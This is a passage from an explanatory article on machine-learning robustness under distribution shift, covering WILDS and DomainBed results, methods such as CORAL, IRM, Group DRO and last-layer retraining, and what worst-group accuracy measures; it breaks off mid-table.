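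Koh and colleagues settled for a train-to-train comparison here because randomly assigned cameras should be about equally hard, but that assumption is unreliable with so few cameras. The validation and test cameras were both chosen at random and new to the model, yet its accuracy was 62.7% on the validation cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras. That difference is more than twice the ID–OOD gap in accuracy. They attribute it partly to different shares of empty pictures. They expect the 16-point gap in macro F1 to remain under a better comparison, but they did not run one.

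Images from new cameras differ in light, angle, vegetation and the animals they show, so the shift includes a label shift. A classifier can also learn spurious correlations, such as that a particular clearing usually means a particular species. Ecologists can use two methods that the standard WILDS models don't, and both usually improve accuracy. They can combine a program's answers over several frames, because the cameras shoot in bursts, and they can first use a separate detector to find the animal in the picture.

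### Camelyon17: a new hospital

Camelyon17 comes from slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Each input is a 96 by 96 pixel patch, and the label is whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The dataset has 455,954 patches, half with tumour and half without. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and earlier research suggests that staining is the main source of variation.

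Average accuracy was 93.2% for the training hospitals, 84.9% for the validation hospital and 70.3% for the test hospital. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, so 70.3% is not an estimate for a typical new hospital. The 84.9% is not one either, because they stopped training each network when it did best on the validation hospital.

The 93.2% ID score for Camelyon17 comes from a validation set; WILDS's *Get started* lists no ID test set for this dataset. The validation patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches and can even overlap with them. Patches from a new slide at a familiar hospital would probably be harder to classify, so the 22.9-point gap may include the effect of new patients as well as of a new hospital.

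Koh and colleagues avoided this in a small mixed-to-test experiment, moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and testing on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which is good evidence that unfamiliarity with the hospital causes much of the loss.

Accuracy also varied widely between runs. Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images. The standard deviation was 6.4 points on the test hospital and 3.1 on the validation hospital. Some of the networks did well on the test hospital, but the researchers could not reliably identify them from the training or validation data. The results also depended on which data they used to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. When they used the ID validation set instead of the fourth hospital, accuracy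 rose to 98.7% on the training hospitals and fell to 65.8% on the test hospital.

WILDS therefore specifies ten runs on Camelyon17, compared with three on most of the other datasets. The standard deviation between runs is 6.4 points, so the average of ten runs still has a standard error of about 2 points (6.4 / √10). If two methods both vary this much, a difference of less than about 6 points between their averages could easily be due to chance. Scores on most WILDS datasets vary less between runs. Across the datasets other than CivilComments and Amazon, whose OOD scores depend on small groups, the standard deviation averages 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 ID.

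### RxRx1: a new batch of experiments

The biotechnology company Recursion produced RxRx1 by treating human cells with short pieces of RNA, each designed to suppress one gene. The input is a microscope image of the cells, and the label is one of 1,139 treatments (including no treatment). Recursion repeated the experiment in 51 batches. Temperature, humidity and chemical concentrations vary a little from batch to batch, which changes how the cells look. These differences, called batch effects, make it hard to compare results across batches.

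Training uses 33 batches, validation 4 and testing 14. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 35.9% on the training batches and 29.9% on the new ones, a gap of 6.0 points. The mixed-to-test comparison gave 39.8%, a gap of 9.9 points. Better control narrowed the gap for wheat but widened it here, because the training batches contain slightly more of a rare cell type on which the models do badly. The train-to-train comparison therefore set the ID score too low.

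Even the better comparison may overstate how much batch effects reduce accuracy. Recursion photographed each well, a small compartment of cells, in two places. For the ID scores, one picture of a well is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Most treatments have only one well per batch, so a network could identify the treatment by recognizing something peculiar to that well rather than the treatment's effect.

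The accuracies are also low partly because Koh and colleagues simplified the data, keeping three of the six colour channels and using smaller images to make the dataset easier to handle. In an earlier public competition with the fuller data, the best teams classified the same test batches almost perfectly. They used larger networks and some labelled test images, and they exploited the layout of the experiment, in which the same treatments always appear together on a plate.

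### FMoW and PovertyMap: time and region together

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images, each labeled with one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping mall or road bridge. Each domain is a combination of year and region. The 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. The years between are reserved for validation. All five regions appear in every split, so the dataset combines domain generalization over time with subpopulation shift over regions. Models are scored by their accuracy on the region where they do worst.

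Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on earlier images to 53.0% on later ones. The regional results are far less even:

| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 (%) | Accuracy, 2016–2018 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |

On images from the training years, Africa had the second-highest accuracy, so a developer who compared regions only on those images would not have seen a problem there. Checking only the average over time would have shown a loss of 6.7 points, but not that the failure appears when time and region change together.

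Koh and colleagues confirmed the role of time by training a network on the same amount of data, but with half of it from after 2013. Worst-region accuracy on the later images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. They conclude that the large disparity between regions arises only when time and region both shift. Including recent images in the training data reduced the gap between the worst region and the average from 20.7 points to 8.8, so their conclusion holds for most of the disparity but not all of it.

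It is unclear why accuracy fell so much in Africa. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, where accuracy remained the highest of any region. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure differs more from that of the data-rich regions and may have changed more over the period. They also point to label shift, since African images show far fewer recreational facilities and more single homes. This difference could explain the fall only if the mix of buildings in the African images changed between the two periods. They found no sudden change in accuracy when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014.

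PovertyMap shows a milder form of the same effect. From satellite images of 19,669 places in 23 African countries, a network estimates an index of household wealth, so the task is regression rather than classification. The score is the correlation between the estimates and survey results, averaged over five different divisions of the countries into training, validation and test sets. In new countries, the overall correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. But a network can do well on this measure by telling towns from villages, because towns are richer. When urban and rural areas were scored separately, the lower of the two correlations fell further, from 0.57 to 0.45.

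Shifts do not always compound this way. In the Amazon reviews, accuracy varied by a similar amount between reviewers whether or not the training data included their earlier reviews.

### What Koh and colleagues left out

WILDS cannot show how often real shifts do harm, because its first criterion for including a dataset was a large drop in performance. According to an announcement from the Stanford AI Lab, WILDS excluded data on driving, policing and computational biology because either performance did not fall much or factors other than distribution shift caused the disparities.

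The policing data record New York police officers' stops of pedestrians under the "stop-and-frisk" policy. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy, which they call racially discriminatory, and used the records only as a realistic case. They set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon. Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians.

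Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so this is not a subpopulation shift that harms a minority. When Koh and colleagues trained a model on the same number of examples, all of Black pedestrians, precision for that group was 13.1%, no better than before. Local training data did not help in the Bronx either, the borough with the lowest precision (7.4% with it, 7.5% without). Since training on the right distribution did not help, the shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Precision also depends on what share of the people stopped in each group have weapons. The police had stopped Black people on much weaker grounds, and those stopped were a fifth as likely to have a weapon as the white people stopped.

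In the biological data, a model predicts where certain proteins attach to DNA in a type of cell it has not seen. For a protein called MAX, average precision was 68.3 on familiar cell types and 45.0 on liver cells. But a model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6, so almost half of the 23-point gap came from the liver data being harder. Results varied so much between cell types that Koh and colleagues did not trust a benchmark based on a single one. When they tested on different cell types in turn, the average gap for MAX shrank to about 5 points, which they did not consider significant.

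Several other shifts caused little loss. On BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes, a classifier that lists the kinds of object in a picture did about as well with new drivers, weather, times and places. Earlier studies of the same data and shifts had found clear losses when a model had to locate or outline objects. Koh and colleagues speculate that performance falls more on such tasks because they are harder. Performance mostly dropped only modestly on product reviews from new years or categories, and on Yelp reviews from new users or years.

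## Do training methods built for distribution shift beat ordinary training?

On image datasets, methods built for distribution shift have rarely beaten well-tuned ordinary training (ERM). Larger gains have come from altering the training images, adding unlabelled images from the new domain, and using bigger pretrained networks. The evidence comes mainly from WILDS and from DomainBed, a testbed that gives every method the same tuning budget. Some researchers object that most of these datasets cannot show the benefit of a robust method.

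### What CORAL and IRM add to the loss

ERM pools the training data and ignores which hospital or camera each image came from. CORAL and IRM use this information by adding a penalty to the average loss:

total loss = average loss + λ · penalty

The setting λ controls how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0, both methods are the same as ERM.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the features of different domains, meaning the activations in the network's last layer before the classifier. If μ_d is the mean of the features in domain d and C_d is their covariance, the penalty for two domains d and e is

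‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²

If one hospital's stain shifts the features, this penalty pushes the network towards features that the stain doesn't affect. But if one camera mostly photographs turkeys and another mostly antelopes, the features of their images should differ, and forcing them to match can remove information about the species.

IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks at how features relate to labels. Let φ be the part of the network that computes the features, w a linear classifier on top of it, and R_d the average loss in domain d. IRM looks for features φ that allow a single classifier to be optimal everywhere:

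w minimizes R_d(w ∘ φ) in every training domain d

If grass correctly indicates a cow in 95% of the pictures from one region and 70% of those from another, the best weight for grass differs between the regions, so IRM penalizes a network that relies on it. Solving IRM exactly is impractical for a neural network. The usual version multiplies the network's outputs f by a number s and penalizes the squared gradient of R_d(s · f) with respect to s at s = 1. The penalty is large when a small change in scale would noticeably lower the loss in domain d.

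### The WILDS baselines

Koh and colleagues trained both methods on WILDS and chose λ using the OOD validation set. The table gives OOD scores for the image classification datasets, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 70.3 (6.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
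| RxRx1 (accuracy) | 29.9 (0.4) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| FMoW (worst-region accuracy) | 32.3 (1.3) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |

CORAL's gain of 1.8 points on iWildCam is the only improvement over ERM. On Camelyon17, CORAL scored 10.8 points below ERM. That gap is more than three times the standard error over ten runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss, did not beat ERM on any of these datasets.

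CORAL and IRM both clearly beat ERM on only one WILDS dataset, the online comments in CivilComments, where they scored 65.6 and 66.3 against ERM's 56.0. Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to their code, which showed the network more examples from the minority group, and not to the penalties. They also point out that CORAL was designed for a different task, domain adaptation, where unlabelled images from the test domain are available during training.

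### DomainBed's equal tuning budget

Earlier papers had reported many successes for domain generalization methods, but they used different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed to compare nine methods under the same conditions. They held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and tried 20 random choices of settings for every method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. For all images except MNIST's handwritten digits, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with the same image alterations, such as random crops and colour changes.

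| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM (%) | CORAL (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How a digit's colour relates to its label | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | The angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | The source of the photographs | 77.4 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 85.7 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | 67.5 | 68.6 | 66.6 |
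| Terra Incognita | The location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| DomainNet | Style, such as photographs or sketches | 41.2 | 41.8 | 35.7 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

The published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend ERM or CORAL, which had the highest average.

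This near-tie arises partly because many of the methods turn into ERM when their penalty is set to zero, so the search over settings can always select something close to ERM. Three repetitions are also too few to rule out small gains.

The comparison with older published results is weaker evidence than the comparison under equal conditions, because some of the older papers used the smaller ResNet-18. In the 2020 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, ERM beat the best earlier average on all four datasets they compared. By the 2021 version, a newer method, RSC, had reported 87.8% on PACS against ERM's 85.5%, and they claimed an advantage for ERM only on the average over datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes DomainBed as revealing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz more cautiously wrote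 that their result does not refute prior work, since better implementations of the competing methods might still beat ERM.

DomainBed's "unseen" domains may also not be entirely new to the networks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the protocol for not addressing pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test domain. ImageNet pretraining exposes a ResNet-50 to over a million photographs before it is trained on PACS. In the 2020 results on PACS, ERM scored 97.8% when photographs were the test domain and 79.1% when sketches were.

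*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept the pretrained network fixed so that only the training objective could affect the results. ERM and IRM both averaged 62.2% on PACS and differed by at most 0.4 points on VLCS and Office-Home. The paper reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own method. These gains may not carry over to DomainBed, where the whole network is fine-tuned and ERM scored over 20 points higher on PACS.

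### Which validation data should choose the model?

Every method has settings to choose, and the test domain's labels should play no part in the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which are ID data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, and repeats this for each of them.
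- Oracle selection uses labelled images from the test domain. It isn't a valid benchmark procedure, but it shows how much better choices could help.

ERM averaged 67.0% with ID validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.9% with the oracle. DomainBed therefore favours ID validation, while WILDS uses a separate OOD validation set, such as images from a fourth hospital. Koh and colleagues found that validating on this OOD set gave their baseline models OOD scores comparable to or higher than ID validation did.

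The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of ERM's 3.2-point difference in DomainBed comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy was 52.0% with ID validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. On the other six datasets, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and another for validation, each trial network trains on a single domain. WILDS keeps all its training domains, and most of its datasets have far more of them. Koh and colleagues suggest the number of domains and differences in procedure as possible reasons for the disagreement. OOD validation seems reasonable when the validation domain differs from the training data in much the same way as the test domain does, but accuracy on cartoons, for example, is a poor guide to accuracy on sketches.

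The model selection rule can also determine whether a method appears to work. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% with ID validation, about the same as ERM. With oracle selection, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ERM. IRM could find a better classifier, but choosing the settings that produced it required labels from the test domain.

### Unlabelled images from the new domain

Hospitals with no labelled slides usually have plenty of unlabelled ones. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WILDS 2.0, which adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples. The methods could train on unlabelled images from the test hospital for Camelyon17 and from the test years for FMoW. For iWildCam, they used 819,120 unlabelled images from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras.

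CORAL and DANN use these images to make labelled and unlabelled data produce similar features. DANN trains a second network to tell the two apart and penalizes features that make this easy. Self-training methods instead let the classifier label the new images and then train on its answers:

- Pseudo-Label updates these answers continually during training.
- FixMatch does the same, but takes the answer from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains on a heavily altered one.
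- Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" fully on the labelled data. The teacher labels the new images, and a "student" trains on altered versions of them.

SwAV first pretrains the network without labels to group altered copies of the same image together. Ordinary training on the labelled data follows. The table gives out-of-distribution (OOD) scores.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
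| ERM, unaltered images | 30.6 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| ERM, altered images | 32.2 | 82.0 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9 | 34.1 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 68.4 | 34.6 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 91.4 | 36.3 |
| ERM with labels for the extra images | 44.0 | – | 58.7 |

Simple image augmentation added 11.2 points on Camelyon17, more than any further method gained when combined with it. The augmentation includes random colour changes, which resemble the differences in staining between hospitals. If a method that uses augmentation beats ERM without it on this dataset, much of the gain may therefore come from the augmentation.

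Noisy Student and SwAV brought further gains on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and their results varied less between runs. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that Pseudo-Label and FixMatch did worse because they rely on the classifier's predictions from the start of training, when many are wrong. No method beat ERM on iWildCam. The extra images contain useful information, since ERM gained 11.8 points when trained with their labels, but no method extracted it without them. The same is largely true on FMoW, where Noisy Student gained 3.0 points and ERM trained with the labels gained 23.9.

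Faulty code is unlikely to have caused the failures, because when Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on a standard test that moves from photographs to sketches, all except CORAL beat ERM. Methods that adapt well to sketches can still fail on images from a new camera. On wheat detection and poverty mapping, every method they tried scored below ERM.

### Bigger networks or better methods?

The highest iWildCam score on Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a page that collects published results, is a macro F1 of 46.0, dated December 2022. It comes from FLYP, which fine-tunes a network with the same kind of image–text matching used to pretrain it. Comparing it with plain ERM on different networks gives a rough idea of where the improvement came from:

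| Network and training | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 32.2 |
| PNASNet, ERM | 38.5 |
| ViT-L (a large vision transformer), ERM | 41.4 |
| ViT-L, Model Soups (averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks) | 43.3 |
| ViT-L, FLYP | 46.0 |

Changing the network and its pretraining while keeping ERM accounts for 9.2 of the 13.8 points between the first row and the last. FLYP adds the other 4.6, although some of that may come from its higher image resolution. The split is approximate because different teams tuned the networks. Even so, switching to a stronger network with ERM gained more than any adaptation method in WILDS 2.0 did on ResNet-50.

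In WILDS 2.0, SwAV has the best result on Camelyon17 (91.4%) and Noisy Student has the best on FMoW (37.8%). SwAV's 9.4-point gain over augmented ERM comes from pretraining, though on slides from the test hospital rather than general web images. Noisy Student's 3.0-point gain on FMoW comes from the training method. Both results date from 2021, and larger networks may have exceeded them since.

### Can the benchmarks detect a robust method?

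ERM may do well partly because of the choice of datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these datasets contain no shift that would harm a classifier for using spurious correlations. If ID and OOD accuracy rise together, a feature that helps on the training distribution usually helps on the test distribution too, and a method that discards it will score lower.

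Colored MNIST makes the argument concrete. Its creators flipped a quarter of the labels, so the shape of a digit predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Suppose colour predicts it 90% of the time in training. Where the two disagree, the best classifier for the training data follows colour, so its test accuracy equals the share p of test images whose colour matches the label:

- If p = 80%, the colour classifier scores 80% and a shape classifier 75%. The more robust classifier looks worse.
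- If p = 10%, the colour classifier scores 10% and the shape classifier still scores 75%.

The shape classifier scores higher on the test only when p is below 75%, so the correlation must do more than weaken slightly. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states more generally that the non-causal correlation must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to noise.

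Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading out-of-distribution datasets and found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are still linearly related on most of them. They recommend building benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which features occur together. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

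A line fitted to a whole test set can also hide failures on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD sets for groups of images on which the positive correlation breaks down, and found large ones. Such a search can find some of these images by chance, so the result is most convincing where the groups have recognizable content and the pattern holds for models not used in the search.

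The argument explains why a robust method might go unnoticed, but not why existing methods also fail where spurious correlations do change. *OoD-Bench* (2021) found that several methods beat ERM on Colored MNIST, with IRM the best. On the more realistic CelebA (faces) and NICO (objects in different contexts), no method beat ERM by a large margin, and IRM did not beat it at all. CORAL and IRM also scored below ERM on Camelyon17, where the trend is absent or even reversed.

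The training domains may not reveal which features are spurious. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested methods on a Colored MNIST domain where the usual link between colour and label is reversed. Adding a training domain with the usual link barely improved accuracy on the reversed domain, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst domain's accuracy much closer to the median.

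More recent methods may do better when they have some data from the new domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that most older methods do poorly on three spurious-correlation benchmarks, and that some do worse than ERM. The paper's own method uses a small amount of unlabelled target data and gains 38.9 points over ERM on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. These results support one point made by Salaudeen and colleagues, that a large improvement can appear when the benchmark contains the right shift.

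A benchmark can still show improvement when its ID and OOD scores closely follow a line. FMoW scores do so in the results of Miller and colleagues, but Noisy Student raised the OOD score by 3.0 points and the ID score by only 0.7. A method can move above the line by learning something useful about the new domain, even if relying on spurious features doesn't lower the test score.

These datasets can therefore fairly be called "misspecified" as tests of reliance on spurious correlations, the purpose Salaudeen and colleagues discuss, but WILDS has a broader purpose. An ecologist who installs new cameras wants the highest accuracy on the pictures they take, and if vegetation still helps to identify species there, a classifier that ignores it is worse for the job. However, it would be risky to assume that a classifier that uses vegetation will still work well when the vegetation changes.

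*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) argues that a benchmark is valid only if ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), fails on it, citing DomainBed's finding that ERM can be surprisingly robust. This requirement makes sense for testing whether a method reduces reliance on spurious features. But benchmarks chosen this way cannot show how often ERM is good enough in practice, because they leave out the datasets where it performs well.

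## What does worst-group accuracy measure?

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the predefined group of test images where it does worst. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of the images in a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 40% of the images in a second group that makes up the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

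Under a subpopulation shift, where only the proportions of the groups change, the lower figure is a guarantee. If a_g is the accuracy on group g and β_g is that group's share of the new data, then

accuracy = Σ β_g a_g ≥ min a_g

because a weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term. In the example, an even split between the groups would give an accuracy of 69%, and data from the small group alone would give 40%. No other mixture gives less. The guarantee holds only if the images within each group look the same as before and no new groups appear. It is also a floor and not a forecast, since most mixtures give a much higher accuracy.

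### How the benchmarks define groups

In most of these benchmarks, a group is a combination of a class and an attribute that is spuriously correlated with it, such as the background. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and water.

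They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task is to decide whether a person has blond hair. The attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men.

| Dataset | Group | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
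| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| CelebA | Women, blond | 22,880 |
| CelebA | Men, blond | 1,387 |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Its table seems to swap the two types of bird, so the labels here follow Sagawa and colleagues' description.

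CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of online comments, has 16 groups. Each combines a label (toxic or non-toxic) with a mention of one of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim. The groups overlap, because one comment can mention several identities. Comments that mention none of the eight belong to no group, so accuracy on them can be lower than the worst-group accuracy.

*BREEDS* (2020) merges ImageNet classes into broader ones, then trains classifiers on some subclasses of each broader class and tests them on the others. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and spaniels and then be tested on poodles. Accuracy on the training subclasses gives no lower bound on test accuracy, because the test subclasses are new groups. People also took the test, and the change of subclass did not significantly affect their performance.

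*MetaShift* (2022) sorts existing photographs by context into 12,868 sets across 410 classes and provides a score for how far apart any two sets are. One common test uses cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. Its groups are more even in size than those in Waterbirds, with 196 of the 2,276 training images in the smallest group.

### How Group DRO works

The 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the Waterbirds training set, so they have little influence on the average loss that ERM minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss:

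min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average training loss on group g. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their version changes the groups' weights gradually:

1. Give every group g the same weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random and draw a training image from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
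4. Take a gradient step on the image's loss, multiplied by q_g.
5. Return to step 2.

If two groups each have a weight of 0.5, η is 0.1 and the image has a loss of 3, the weight of the image's group rises to 0.57 and the other group's falls to 0.43. A group whose loss stays high has more and more influence on the network. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM. The method needs a group label for every training image, but the finished classifier receives only the image.

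### Why strong regularization was needed

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks with both methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets, in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, many epochs | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
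| One epoch only | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Best settings from a wider search | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |

With standard settings, Group DRO brought no improvement on CelebA. Both methods classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the smallest group. The largest group loss was therefore close to zero, and Group DRO had little left to reduce. A large network can reach such low training loss by relying on the background for most birds and memorizing the few exceptions, but memorizing them doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly under these settings, but Group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

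Regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues either increased the penalty on large weights by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or stopped training after one pass through the data. The network then misclassifies some training images, and the training objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

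The strongly penalized Group DRO network still generalized less well on small groups. Its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

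The improvement in worst-group accuracy came with lower average accuracy. With the best settings, Group DRO averaged 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.9% on CelebA, compared with 97.0% and 94.9% for ERM. ERM is the better choice for someone who is confident that the training proportions will persist and who cares equally about every image.

On CivilComments, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 56.0%, little better than guessing between two labels. Koh and colleagues report that Group DRO raises it to 70.0%.

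### Balancing, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining

A simpler remedy is to balance the groups before training. Idrissi and colleagues discarded images at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. They also tried keeping all the data and sampling each group equally often. In addition, they tried balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

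| Method | Group labels for training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.8 |
| Drawing classes equally often | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 |
| Drawing groups equally often | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 |

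On these three datasets, the methods that use group labels did not differ significantly. Group DRO had a clear lead only on MultiNLI, a text dataset, where it scored 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the spurious correlation in MultiNLI is too mild to justify discarding so much data. They also suggest that, since such small training sets work well, the benchmarks may be too easy or the other methods may make poor use of the remaining images. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they did not have to learn what a bird looks like from 224 pictures.

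ERM scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Tuning is the likely reason, since Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and picked the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds fell from 28 points in the earlier study to less than 2 in this one, so much of the original gain was achievable without changing the training objective.

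*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, JTT, that tries to identify the neglected images without group labels. An ordinary network is first trained briefly, and a new network is then trained on a dataset that repeats the images the first one misclassified several times over. Liu and colleagues assume that the first network relies on the spurious correlation, so it mostly misclassifies images where the correlation fails, such as waterbirds on land. They report an average gain of 16.2 points in worst-group accuracy over ERM on two image and two text datasets, which is 75% of the gain from Group DRO. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison on the same four sources of data, the average gain was only 0.6 points, again because ERM did much better.

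In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko and colleagues keep an ordinarily trained network and refit only its last layer on data with balanced groups, a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR). *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR's worst-group accuracy as 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for Group DRO. DFR needs group labels only for a validation set. Its success suggests that the ordinary network had already learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final decision.

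### Results across twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In the main experiment, no method had group labels for training or tuning, so methods that need groups used the classes instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for some of the methods and datasets. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and Living17 is a BREEDS dataset with 17 classes.

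| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Living17 | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 82.1 | 27.7 | 59.9 |
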